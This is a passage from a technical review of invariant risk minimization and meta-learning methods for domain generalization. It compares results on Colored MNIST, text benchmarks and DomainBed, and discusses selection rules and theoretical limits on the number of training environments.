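| IRMv1 | 73.2% | 71.7% | 58.5 ± 2.5% | 18% |
| V-REx | 75.0% | 73.4% | 61.3 ± 1.4% | 17% |
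| Meta-IRM | 70.6% | 70.5% | 68.3 ± 2.3% | 3% |

With all the data, meta-IRM beats IRMv1 by 3.5 percentage points and V-REx by 1.8 on the reversed test set. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten trials, the lead over V-REx is nearly four standard errors, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But all three methods beat ERM by more than 50 points, and IRMv1 and V-REx do so without meta-learning.

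The lead comes from ignoring colour more completely. By the same estimate, accuracy on images where the models don't follow colour is 70.8% for both meta-IRM and V-REx and 70.3% for IRMv1. All three therefore recognise the shapes about equally well, and somewhat worse than Arjovsky and colleagues' greyscale network, which scored 73.0%.

With half the data, IRMv1 lost 8.4 points on the reversed test set and V-REx lost 7.3, but meta-IRM lost only 2.1. This is meta-IRM's clearest advantage on the standard task. V-REx also gained 3.5 points where colour is 90% reliable, as expected if it had gone back to using colour.

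The training schedule may be as much the cause as the objective. A network memorises a small data set sooner than a large one, and the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties have little effect once it has done so. If Bae and colleagues left the penalty schedule unchanged, the penalty weight may have jumped too late for the smaller data set. Meta-IRM has no such jump, and its stopping rule depends on the losses. Re-tuning the schedule for each amount of data would separate the two explanations.

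### More classes, a second shortcut and text

The other experiments change the task. The table gives accuracy on test data where the planted correlation no longer holds.

| | ERM | IRMv1 | Meta-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, five classes | 41.0% | 62.0 ± 2.4% | 74.0 ± 3.6% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | 39.2% | 58.6 ± 2.5% | 73.4 ± 3.2% |
| Two spurious features | – | 13.4 ± 0.3% | 54.5 ± 4.0% |
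| Punctuated SST-2, with label noise | – | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| Punctuated SST-2, without label noise | – | 67.4% | 73.0% |

With five and ten classes, Meta-IRM beats IRMv1 by 12.0 and 14.8 points, its largest leads over an IRMv1 model that had learned something useful. However, Bae and colleagues copied these IRMv1 scores from *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) instead of running the method themselves, so the leads include the effect of any differences in network, settings and tuning between the two papers.

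Meta-IRM's scores are also higher than those of the greyscale ERM model listed for comparison. That model cannot use colour, so at least part of meta-IRM's lead probably comes from better training in general. With ten classes, meta-IRM scored 79.5% on the training data, above the 75% limit for a model that ignores colour, so it must still have used some colour or memorised some noisy labels.

**Two spurious features.** Here Bae and colleagues added a patch to the images as a second misleading feature, and again trained on two environments. IRMv1 and V-REx both failed completely. Suppose the patch agrees with the label as often as colour does, and independently of it. A model might follow the two features when they agree and use shape, with 70% accuracy, when they don't. In the first training environment its accuracy would be

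$$0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.936$$

The same calculation gives 86.4% in the second training environment and 13.6% on the reversed test set. IRMv1 scored 93.5% and 86.4% in the two training environments and 13.4% on the test set, and V-REx was within 0.1 points of IRMv1 on all three. Both methods seem to have learned what ERM would learn.

Meta-IRM avoided the shortcuts but barely learned the task. Its test accuracy was 54.5%, less than a fifth of the way from chance (50%) to the 75% limit. Random guessing would beat IRMv1 by 36.6 points on this test set, which accounts for most of meta-IRM's 41.1-point lead over IRMv1. Meta-IRM also scored only 58.1% and 56.8% on the two training distributions, so its low test accuracy was not a failure to transfer. Both the auxiliary term and the stopping rule favour equal losses across environments, which a model can achieve by giving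 nearly even odds for every image.

IRMv1 can fail in the same way. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that a version of IRMv1 trained with a penalty had a final loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two variants of Colored MNIST, which is the loss of a model that always predicts even odds ($\ln 2 = 0.693$). In one variant ERM had a test loss of 1.44, so a useless model would have looked like a large improvement if it had been compared only with ERM.

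Choe and colleagues introduced Punctuated SST-2, which adapts the Colored MNIST design to sentences from film reviews, with punctuation replacing colour as the spurious feature. Meta-IRM and IRMv1 perform indistinguishably with label noise, but meta-IRM leads by 5.6 points without it.

In the version without noise, the words predict the sentiment more reliably, so the model gains less from using punctuation. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 failed worst where the invariant feature was the better predictor. The lead may therefore partly reflect this weakness of IRMv1.

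### Networks, tuning and attempts to repeat the results

Bae and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer, but IRM-style penalties often stop working in larger networks. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue that overfitting is the main cause, and show theoretically that IRM reduces to ERM when a model overfits. When Zhang and colleagues widened the hidden layer on Colored MNIST beyond the usual 390 units, nearly all the IRM methods they tested lost accuracy. It is unclear whether meta-IRM would work better in larger networks, because its inner product of gradients also shrinks as the training loss approaches zero.

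The paper gives neither the hyperparameter values nor the ranges searched, so readers can't tell whether each method received the same amount of tuning. This is a serious gap for a method with this many settings, especially when it leads V-REx by under two points on the standard task. The paper is marked as work in progress, and Bae and colleagues still cite it as a preprint on their project page.

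No independent group appears to have repeated the Colored MNIST experiments. The closest study is on loan defaults, by Jiang and colleagues, who implemented meta-IRM as a baseline for LightMIRM, their faster version of it. They used 1.4 million loan records, training on 2016 to 2019 and testing on 2020, and treated each Chinese province as an environment. The data had no planted spurious feature, and the test covered later records from known provinces.

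AUC and the KS statistic measure how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The KS statistic is the largest distance between the cumulative score distributions of the two groups.

| | Mean KS | Worst province, KS | Mean AUC | Worst province, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.578 | 0.389 | 0.836 | 0.744 |
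| ERM, fine-tuned for each province | 0.577 | 0.414 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| V-REx | 0.576 | 0.400 | 0.833 | 0.747 |
| Meta-IRM | 0.578 | 0.407 | 0.833 | 0.746 |
| LightMIRM | 0.579 | 0.418 | 0.835 | 0.752 |

On average, meta-IRM is no better than ERM. It does slightly better than ERM in the worst province, but ERM with fine-tuning beats it there on both measures. Jiang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, so the small differences may be noise. An epoch of meta-IRM took 102 minutes, compared with about nine for LightMIRM.

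### Seven IRM methods on 19 test sets

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 re-evaluation helps show how much a lead of a few points means. They compared seven IRM methods on 19 Colored MNIST test sets, with $p_e$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and averaged the results over ten trials. They did not include Meta-IRM.

The reported metrics are the average accuracy across test sets and the gap between the best and worst. The test sets differ only in $p_e$, the probability that colour contradicts the label, so a fixed model's expected accuracy is linear in $p_e$. The average is therefore the accuracy at $p_e = 0.5$, where colour carries no information, and the gap reflects how much the model uses colour. A model that always follows colour would average 50% with a gap of 90 points. ERM came close, averaging 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points. A greyscale model averaged 73.4% with a gap of 0.3 points.

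The table compares training on all 50,000 images in each update, which is the usual practice, with training on small batches of about 1,000. IRM Games is Ahuja and colleagues' method with one head per environment.

| | Average, all images | Average, small batches | Gap, all images | Gap, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 68.3% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 68.4% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
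| Fishr | 67.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| IRM Games | 65.7% | 67.7% | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Mean of all seven methods | 67.0% | 68.4% | 4.6 | 1.7 |

Small batches raised the mean by 1.4 points and narrowed the differences between the methods. They also did better than three techniques designed to improve training with large batches, the best of which brought the mean to 67.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which they say helps training escape poor solutions.

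Some of the improvement may come from tuning rather than batch size, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the penalty weight, learning rate and warm-up period for small batches but kept the original settings for the full-data runs. Differences of a few tenths of a point are also unreliable, as the paper gives Fishr's full-data average as 67.05%, 67.49% and 67.88% in different places.

The ranking also depended on the test set. With full-data training, IRM Games did best at the standard $p_e = 0.9$, followed by Fishr and IRMv1. When $p_e$ was below 0.4, the order was reversed. Since IRM Games had the lowest average of the three, its high score at 0.9 means its accuracy rose as colour became more misleading. It used colour with the training association slightly reversed, which raises accuracy on the standard test.

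Meta-IRM does not have this problem. Bae and colleagues also tested it over a range of values of $p_e$, and its accuracy was nearly constant. Extrapolating to Zhang and colleagues' range gives a gap of about 0.6 points, smaller than that of any of the seven methods.

Its lead in average accuracy is smaller. The midpoint between its scores at 0.1 and 0.9 is 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for V-REx and 69.2% for IRMv1. By this measure, its lead falls from 3.5 points to 1.5 over IRMv1 and from 1.8 to 0.6 over V-REx. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, IRMv1 gained 1.2 points from small batches and new settings alone. Comparing scores across the two papers would be misleading, because Bae and colleagues' IRMv1 model has a higher midpoint than the average of any of the seven methods in Zhang and colleagues' paper.

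Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on other data with planted correlations. Colored Object contains photographed objects on coloured backgrounds, and CIFAR-MNIST pairs pictures of birds and planes with digits. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise whether a person is smiling, and hair colour is the misleading feature.

| | ERM, average | Seven IRM methods, average | ERM, gap | Seven IRM methods, gap |
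|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Object | 41.1% | 62.4–65.1% | 86.4 | 3.3–5.6 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4% | 60.1–63.0% | 85.5 | 4.1–8.8 |
| CelebA | 72.4% | 72.2–72.9% | 10.7 | 9.4–12.3 |

The IRM methods beat ERM by about 20 points on the first two data sets and made almost no difference on CelebA. ERM's small gap on CelebA suggests that it relied little on hair colour, so the other methods had little to correct.

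A planted correlation can make IRMv1 perform worse than ERM. Following Kamath and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST to 10% and made colour mismatch the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, so shape was the better predictor. ERM averaged 83.1% accuracy with a gap of 13.8 points, while IRMv1 averaged 76.9% with a gap of 27.7 points.

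### Plain IRMv1 on text

Grunenwald and colleagues' results show how well IRMv1 can perform without meta-learning, which they did not test. As described earlier, they planted three kinds of spurious correlation in three collections of text and trained a linear layer on a frozen language model. Each cell gives ERM's accuracy on the reversed test data, then IRMv1's, and then, in brackets, the change in accuracy on data like the training data.

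| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the feature | 11.7% → 67.2% (−5.6) | 41.7% → 79.8% (−4.1) | 14.7% → 72.8% (−2.2) |
| A hidden factor | 50.1% → 63.8% (−3.6) | 24.4% → 69.9% (−11.7) | 62.2% → 69.1% (−2.2) |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% (−5.5) | 75.6% → 83.6% (−4.5) | 20.9% → 70.1% (−7.8) |

In the book-review and film-plot tasks, which have two classes, IRMv1 scored between 63.8% and 72.8%, so it both learned the task and avoided the shortcut. A model in which only a linear layer is trained has little capacity to memorise tens of thousands of texts, which favours IRMv1.

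IRMv1's gain over ERM depends heavily on label noise. In the runs used to choose the penalty weight, Grunenwald and colleagues varied the share of wrong training labels from zero to 25%. They tested both methods on news articles with a planted token generated from the label. With clean labels, accuracy on the reversed data was 80.7% for ERM and 73.3% for IRMv1. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRMv1 rose to 80.5%. Noise weakens the link between the text and its label, so ERM relies more on the planted token. It also keeps the training loss from approaching zero, which may help keep IRMv1's penalty effective.

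Those runs raise doubts about the results for hidden factors. ERM beat every version of IRMv1 in all 12 combinations of text type and noise level. On news articles with 20% noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRMv1 77.0%, whereas in the main results ERM scored 24.4% and IRMv1 69.9%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and its statement that every version of IRMv1 consistently beat ERM is wrong for these runs. The penalty weight was also the one that did best on reversed data, which a user would not normally have.

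Two further experiments used more natural shortcuts. Bias in Bios contains about 397,000 short biographies, and the task is to tell two professions apart. Grunenwald and colleagues selected the training data so that the person's gender matched the majority gender of their profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. It matched in none of the test biographies. Over ten pairs of professions, ERM averaged 43.4% and IRMv1 78.8%.

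The gain was larger for similar professions (43.9 points) than for dissimilar ones (26.9), probably because the text has fewer other clues that distinguish similar professions. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRMv1 improved accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance. These experiments again added 25% label noise to make gender competitive with each profession's vocabulary as a predictor.

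In ActorCorr, the shortcut is an actor's name in a film review. Morgan Freeman's name goes with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. This pairing always holds in one training environment and holds 85% of the time in the other. The table gives accuracy for ERM and for two penalty weights. The overall score pools reviews with no added name, a matching name and a misleading name.

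| | Overall | No added name | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | – | – | – |
| IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

With $\lambda = 100$, IRMv1 gains 9.7 points when the name is misleading but loses accuracy everywhere else. A misleading name lowers its accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM, but the effect has opposite signs in the two classes. Adding Freeman's name to negative reviews lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, while adding Sandler's to positive reviews raises it by 5.1. The model has therefore reversed the association for positive reviews, much as IRM Games did with colour. With $\lambda = 75$, a misleading name has almost no effect on positive reviews but still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 12.4 points.

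## Results when all methods are tuned the same way

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods, and each paper used its own networks and amount of tuning. In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented DomainBed to compare methods under identical conditions. It includes MLDG and IRMv1 but not meta-IRM, so its MLDG results are the nearest test of training on some environments and scoring on others.

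### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed has seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show objects in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita contains pictures of wild animals from cameras at four locations. For each algorithm and data set, the procedure is:

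1. Choose one domain as the test domain and train on the others. Set aside 20% of each domain for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the penalty weight) and train a model with each.
3. Use a selection rule to pick one of the 20 models, and record its accuracy in the test domain.
4. Repeat with every other domain as the test domain, and average the results.

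Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, each time with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. Their error bars therefore include chance variation from the hyperparameter search, which most papers leave out. The first version compared nine algorithms and involved training 45,900 networks.

Step 3 is difficult because nobody has data from the real test domain. DomainBed applies three rules, each with its own assumption:

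- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the set-aside data from all the training domains together. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and scores each model on the domain it missed. It picks the settings with the best average score and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains.
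- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on set-aside data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but use it to see what the algorithm could achieve with better selection. To limit the advantage, they consider only the final state of each of the 20 models.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Like the algorithm itself, the rule requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and if that assumption is wrong, it can undo the benefit of a correct assumption in the algorithm. Meta-IRM's stopping rule provides part of such a rule. It ends training when the losses in the training environments are nearly equal, but it doesn't determine the step size or dropout rate.

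### Colored MNIST under the three rules

The table gives the 2020 results by test environment. Each model trained on the other two environments, so only the third column shows results on the standard Colored MNIST task.

| | Test on $p_e = 0.1$ | Test on $p_e = 0.2$ | Test on $p_e = 0.9$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training-domain validation** | | | | |
| ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
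| MLDG | 71.4% | 73.3% | 10.0% | 51.6% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| **Leave-one-domain-out** | | | | |
| ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| MLDG | 50.3% | 50.1% | 10.1% | 36.9% |
| IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| **Oracle** | | | | |
| ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| MLDG | 71.2% | 73.6% | 30.4% | 58.4% |
| IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only under oracle selection, and that advantage comes entirely from the reversed environment. MLDG has no advantage in that environment under any selection rule, and its 30.4% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

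The first two columns are a much easier test. When $p_e = 0.1$ is the test environment, colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 10% of the other, or 45% of the pooled data. Colour is then nearly useless in training, and ERM learns shape without help. The same happens when $p_e = 0.2$ is the test environment, where colour matches the label in 50% of the pooled data. Two-thirds of the Colored MNIST average is therefore weak evidence of resistance to spurious correlations.

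In the third column, training-domain validation rejects the models that IRM is meant to find. A model that follows colour scores 85% on the held-out training data, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75% on average. Oracle selection found a model with 65.2% among the same 20 random draws, so changing only the selection rule moved IRM from 10% to 65%. Pooling the validation data also hides the difference between the two environments.

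Leave-one-domain-out validation fails differently. With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one to train on, so IRM and MLDG have nothing to compare. Suppose $p_e = 0.1$ is the test environment. A model trained on $p_e = 0.2$ alone follows colour and scores 10% on $p_e = 0.9$. A model trained on $p_e = 0.9$ alone learns the reversed link and scores 20% on $p_e = 0.2$. The average is 15%, so the rule instead selects a network that has learned almost nothing and guesses. This probably explains why so many scores in that part of the table are close to 50%.

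Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published a revised version with 14 algorithms in 2021. The averages changed slightly, but the pattern stayed the same. Under oracle selection, IRM scored 67.7%, V-REx 67.0%, MLDG 58.2% and ERM 57.8%. Under training-domain validation, ARM, which adapts to unlabelled test inputs, scored 56.2%, and the other 13 algorithms scored between 51.4% and 52.1%. A perfect shape predictor in the two easy tests and 10% in the reversed one would average only 53.3%, so ARM must have used more than shape. In the easy tests, its training data include both directions of the colour link, so it can learn to infer the direction from a batch of images and use colour accordingly.

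### Which version of MLDG DomainBed tests

DomainBed uses a first-order version of MLDG, which ignores second derivatives to save computation. If the domains take turns in the two loops and the trial step is small, this halves the reward for gradient agreement. The tuning is also narrow. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts DomainBed's code, and in that copy the only setting specific to MLDG is $\beta$, the weight of the held-out loss, which the search draws between 0.1 and 10. The search never varies the size of the trial step separately from the learning rate.

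The results are therefore weak evidence about how MLDG performs with full second derivatives or long trial steps. But the missing second derivatives are unlikely to explain the failure on the reversed environment. The gradients from both standard training environments favour colour, so a stronger reward for agreement between them would not discourage the model from using it. In Bae and colleagues' ablation, the first-order version of meta-IRM lost accuracy but still made little use of colour.

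The same copy of the code searches a much wider range for IRM's penalty weight, from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. By the earlier calculation, a shape predictor beats a colour predictor only when the weight exceeds about 19. On average, about 12 of 20 draws exceed that value.

### Averages over the seven data sets

The table gives average accuracy over all seven data sets. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains.

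| | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2020 version** | | | |
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| **2021 version** | | | |
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| MLDG | 66.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| ARM | 66.1% | 62.2% | 68.1% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

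MLDG and ERM are within one percentage point of each other in every column. IRM's small lead under oracle selection in 2020 depends entirely on Colored MNIST. Over the other six data sets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

In the 2021 paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule, and that no improvement is statistically significant. The first claim is slightly wrong, because CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation in their own results. As for the second, three repetitions could fail to detect a real difference of about a point. They add that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero. If the search picks those settings, the method will score close to ERM, however well it could do with others.

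ERM's own results improved by more than any of these differences. It scored 85.5% on PACS, whereas the original MLDG paper reported 70.0% for MLDG with an older network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained ERM with ResNet-18, which is smaller than their usual ResNet-50. Over the five non-MNIST data sets, ERM averaged 58.0% with ResNet-18 and 63.3% with ResNet-50. Researchers who give a new method a better network than its baseline can easily mistake the network's effect for the method's.

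*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) goes further and attributes earlier gains largely to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write more cautiously that their result does not refute earlier work, because stronger implementations of some competing methods might still improve on ERM. They add that any negative claim holds only for the setting tested.

### Arithmetic meta-learning

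In 2025, Wang and colleagues used the DomainBed protocol to test arithmetic meta-learning, the variant of Fish with decreasing gradient weights. They used training-domain validation and all five DomainBed data sets other than Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST. The first column below shows their main comparison, in which the ERM and MLDG scores are almost identical to DomainBed's published ones. They trained all four methods themselves for the other two columns. SWAD averages a model's weights over many points in training.

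| | Main comparison | Own runs | Own runs with SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| MLDG | 63.6% | 64.1% | 66.4% |
| Fish | 63.9% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Arithmetic meta-learning | 65.0% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Arithmetic meta-learning leads ERM by 1.7 points in the main comparison, by 1.4 when the same group trains both, and by 0.8 when both use SWAD. ERM with SWAD also beats arithmetic meta-learning without SWAD. These results suggest that weight averaging accounts for part of the gain. Arithmetic meta-learning and Fish both include some averaging in their updates, and weight averaging can make a model more stable without any information about which domain an image came from.

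The choice of optimiser also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues use Adam for the outer loop. When they gave Fish the same optimiser, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.0% on Office-Home and from 78.3% to 79.2% on VLCS. Arithmetic meta-learning scored 69.4% and 79.4%, so its lead over Fish was 0.4 and 0.2 points, down from 0.8 and 1.6 points in the main comparison.

These experiments also did not fully repeat DomainBed's tuning. Wang and colleagues describe a fixed batch size and learning rate, whereas DomainBed picks both at random for each model.

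Their ablation on PACS directly tests whether separating the domains helps. In the first column, each inner-loop batch mixes all the training domains. In the second and third, each inner step uses a single domain, without momentum in the second column and with it in the third.

| | Mixed batches | One domain per step | One domain per step, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
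| Fish | 85.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| Arithmetic meta-learning | 85.9% | 86.5% | 85.7% |

Separating the domains raises Fish's score by 0.8 points and arithmetic meta-learning's by 0.6, but lowers MAML's by 0.9. MAML falls on cartoons (80.8% to 78.5%) and sketches (79.3% to 76.4%) but improves slightly on photographs and paintings. If this MAML is first-order, a possible reason is that its outer-loop update uses only the last gradient, which would then come from a single domain, whereas Fish adds up the gradients from all the domains. So domain labels help only if the outer loop combines the domains suitably.

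Arithmetic meta-learning also beats Fish by 0.6 points with mixed batches, where no step represents a particular domain. This lead is larger than the 0.4-point lead with separate domains, and it cannot come from matching gradients across domains. All of these differences are small for an experiment on one data set. The standard deviation of arithmetic meta-learning on PACS was 0.3 points over three runs.

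On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, Wang and colleagues report 73.1% for ERM, 74.8% for Fish and 76.6% for arithmetic meta-learning. Arithmetic meta-learning's lead over ERM is larger here, but the reported ERM scores also differ more between studies. Gupta and colleagues' ERM model scored 68.6% on the same task with a different training set-up.

For someone who needs accuracy on a new style of image, an improvement from weight averaging is as good as one from invariance. But better accuracy alone doesn't show that a method removes spurious correlations, and these experiments leave out Colored MNIST, the DomainBed data set designed to test for that.

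### What natural shifts test

In DomainBed's other data sets, the domain probably doesn't change which label is right for an image, so the features that work best in training can also work best in the test domain.

Comparing the selection rules gives a rough check of whether a data set contains a shortcut that helps in training but hurts in the test domain. If it does, choosing models by test accuracy should give much better results than choosing them by training-domain accuracy. The table shows this difference in the 2021 results, in percentage points (oracle minus training-domain validation).

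| | ERM | MLDG | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | +6.3 | +6.7 | +15.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | +0.1 | +0.3 | −1.6 |
| PACS | +1.2 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| Office-Home | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Terra Incognita | +6.9 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| DomainNet | +0.4 | +0.4 | −5.9 |

Some differences are negative because the oracle method uses only the final state of each model, and because scores vary between repetitions. For ERM and MLDG, access to test data adds less than two points on five of the seven data sets. On those data sets, selecting by training accuracy mostly gives the same models as selecting by test accuracy. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the difference would also be small if none of the 20 settings produced a model that avoided the shortcut.

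Terra Incognita differs from the other natural data sets in that each camera has its own background, which a network could learn to associate with the animals common at that location. The methods designed for invariance still did not beat ERM. With oracle selection, ERM scored 53.0%, MLDG 52.0%, V-REx 51.4% and IRM 50.5%.

The way benchmarks report accuracy can also hide reliance on a shortcut. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, distinguish two families of image data sets. Domain generalisation data sets have fairly balanced domains, and researchers report average accuracy. Subpopulation-shift data sets are built so that a spurious correlation holds in most examples, and researchers report accuracy for the worst group, usually a minority in which the correlation fails. A model that relies on a shortcut can have high average accuracy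 but low worst-group accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also point out that pretraining can leak information about the test domain. DomainBed's large networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of mostly photographs. In PACS, ERM scores 97.2% when the test domain is photographs, because the network has already learned from millions of similar images, but 79.3% when it is sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that how well a pretrained network generalises to new domains depends mainly on its ImageNet accuracy.

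"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" questions whether the benchmark tasks are realistic or even solvable. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label some, and it is unclear why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify them. The paper suggests medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more useful tests.

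More recent work describes the same problem in terms of the range of shifts the data sets cover. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, introduced separate measures for changes in the inputs and changes in the link between inputs and labels. By these measures, the earlier data sets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proposes conditions under which a learner can feasibly remove a spurious correlation. Colored MNIST roughly meets one of them, because its spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between environments. This favours methods that compare statistics across environments or groups. The shifts in DomainBed's natural data sets are subtler and involve many features, so the conditions may hold less well there. If so, a method can succeed on Colored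 MNIST and still fail to beat ERM elsewhere.

Training set size can also determine whether a benchmark separates the methods. The same paper varied it in its own version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, accuracy in the new environment was 69.0% for ERM, 72.0% for IRM and 82.0% for a model trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3.0 points to 1.0, and the greyscale model's lead over ERM shrank from 13.0 points to 3.0.

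## How many environments are needed, and where they come from

More training examples from the same environments make the estimates for each one more precise, but they don't add new differences between environments. If the environments are too few or too similar, a spurious feature can look as stable as an invariant one.

### Counting environments in the linear case

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each example has some invariant features, whose averages depend on the label in the same way everywhere, and $d$ environmental features, whose averages $y\mu_e$ change with the environment $e$. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the learner observes only a mixture of them. If the mixture and the representation are both linear, the best invariant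 predictor solves the IRM problem if and only if

$$E > d$$

where $E$ is the number of training environments.

This is because a representation can include a weighted sum of the environmental features, $p \cdot z$, with $p$ of length 1. In environment $e$, the best head gives this sum the weight $2\,p \cdot \mu_e / \sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise variance. The sum satisfies IRM's constraint if this weight is the same in every environment. There are $d$ free numbers (the direction of $p$ and the common weight), and each environment adds one equation, which removes one degree of freedom. A solution exists if $E \le d$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent.

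Two environments and two environmental features are enough to show the failure. The table gives each feature's average when $y = 1$. The noise variance is 1 throughout.

| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Training environment 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Test environment | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Each feature changes between the training environments, but their sum does not. Suppose there is also an invariant feature that predicts the label with 75% accuracy. The sum alone reaches 85.6% accuracy in both training environments, and combining it with the invariant feature raises this to 89.6%. The combined predictor satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, so IRM selects it over the invariant feature alone. The combined predictor's accuracy in the test environment is 29.7%.

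A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because the sum would average 2 there. Averages of 0.75 and 0.75 would leave the sum's average unchanged at 1.5, so the new environment has to differ in a direction that changes this average.

This result concerns the IRM constraint itself and assumes unlimited data, so a better algorithm for solving IRM does not help. Meta-learning does not help in this example either, because the sum and the label have the same joint distribution in both training environments. A predictor that uses the sum therefore has equal losses and matching gradients in the two environments, and a head fitted in one is optimal in the other. The sum also gives lower meta-losses than the invariant feature alone. Any learner would need a further assumption about which features to rely on.

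Most image benchmarks have far fewer environments than this. The models in DomainBed train on two to five, while photographs can differ in background, lighting, camera and many other ways. Colored MNIST is an exception, with two environments and one spurious feature. Bae and colleagues' experiment with a colour and a patch has too few environments, but the theorem may not explain why IRMv1 fails there, because if the two features weaken together, their averages are not linearly independent and no useful combination of them stays constant.

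The number of environments needed also depends on how freely a learner can combine features. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments identify every invariant predictor if the set of possible inputs is finite and the environments vary analytically (very smoothly) with some parameters. A finite set of inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and a non-invariant grouping would look invariant only by coincidence. With continuous features, a learner can adjust the combination until that coincidence occurs. It is also not enough for the environments to vary continuously. Kamath and colleagues construct a case in which a learner trained on a quarter of the parameter range finds invariances that fail in the rest.

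### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

With nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM can fail unless the training environments nearly cover the space of possible environments. Their proof constructs a representation that works in two ways:

1. Draw a ball around the environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its examples. Inside the balls, keep only the invariant features.
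2. Outside the balls, keep everything, and let the head use the environmental features as ERM would.

The predictor matches the best invariant one on all but a fraction of the training data. When the noise variance is 1, that fraction is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-d \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big)$$

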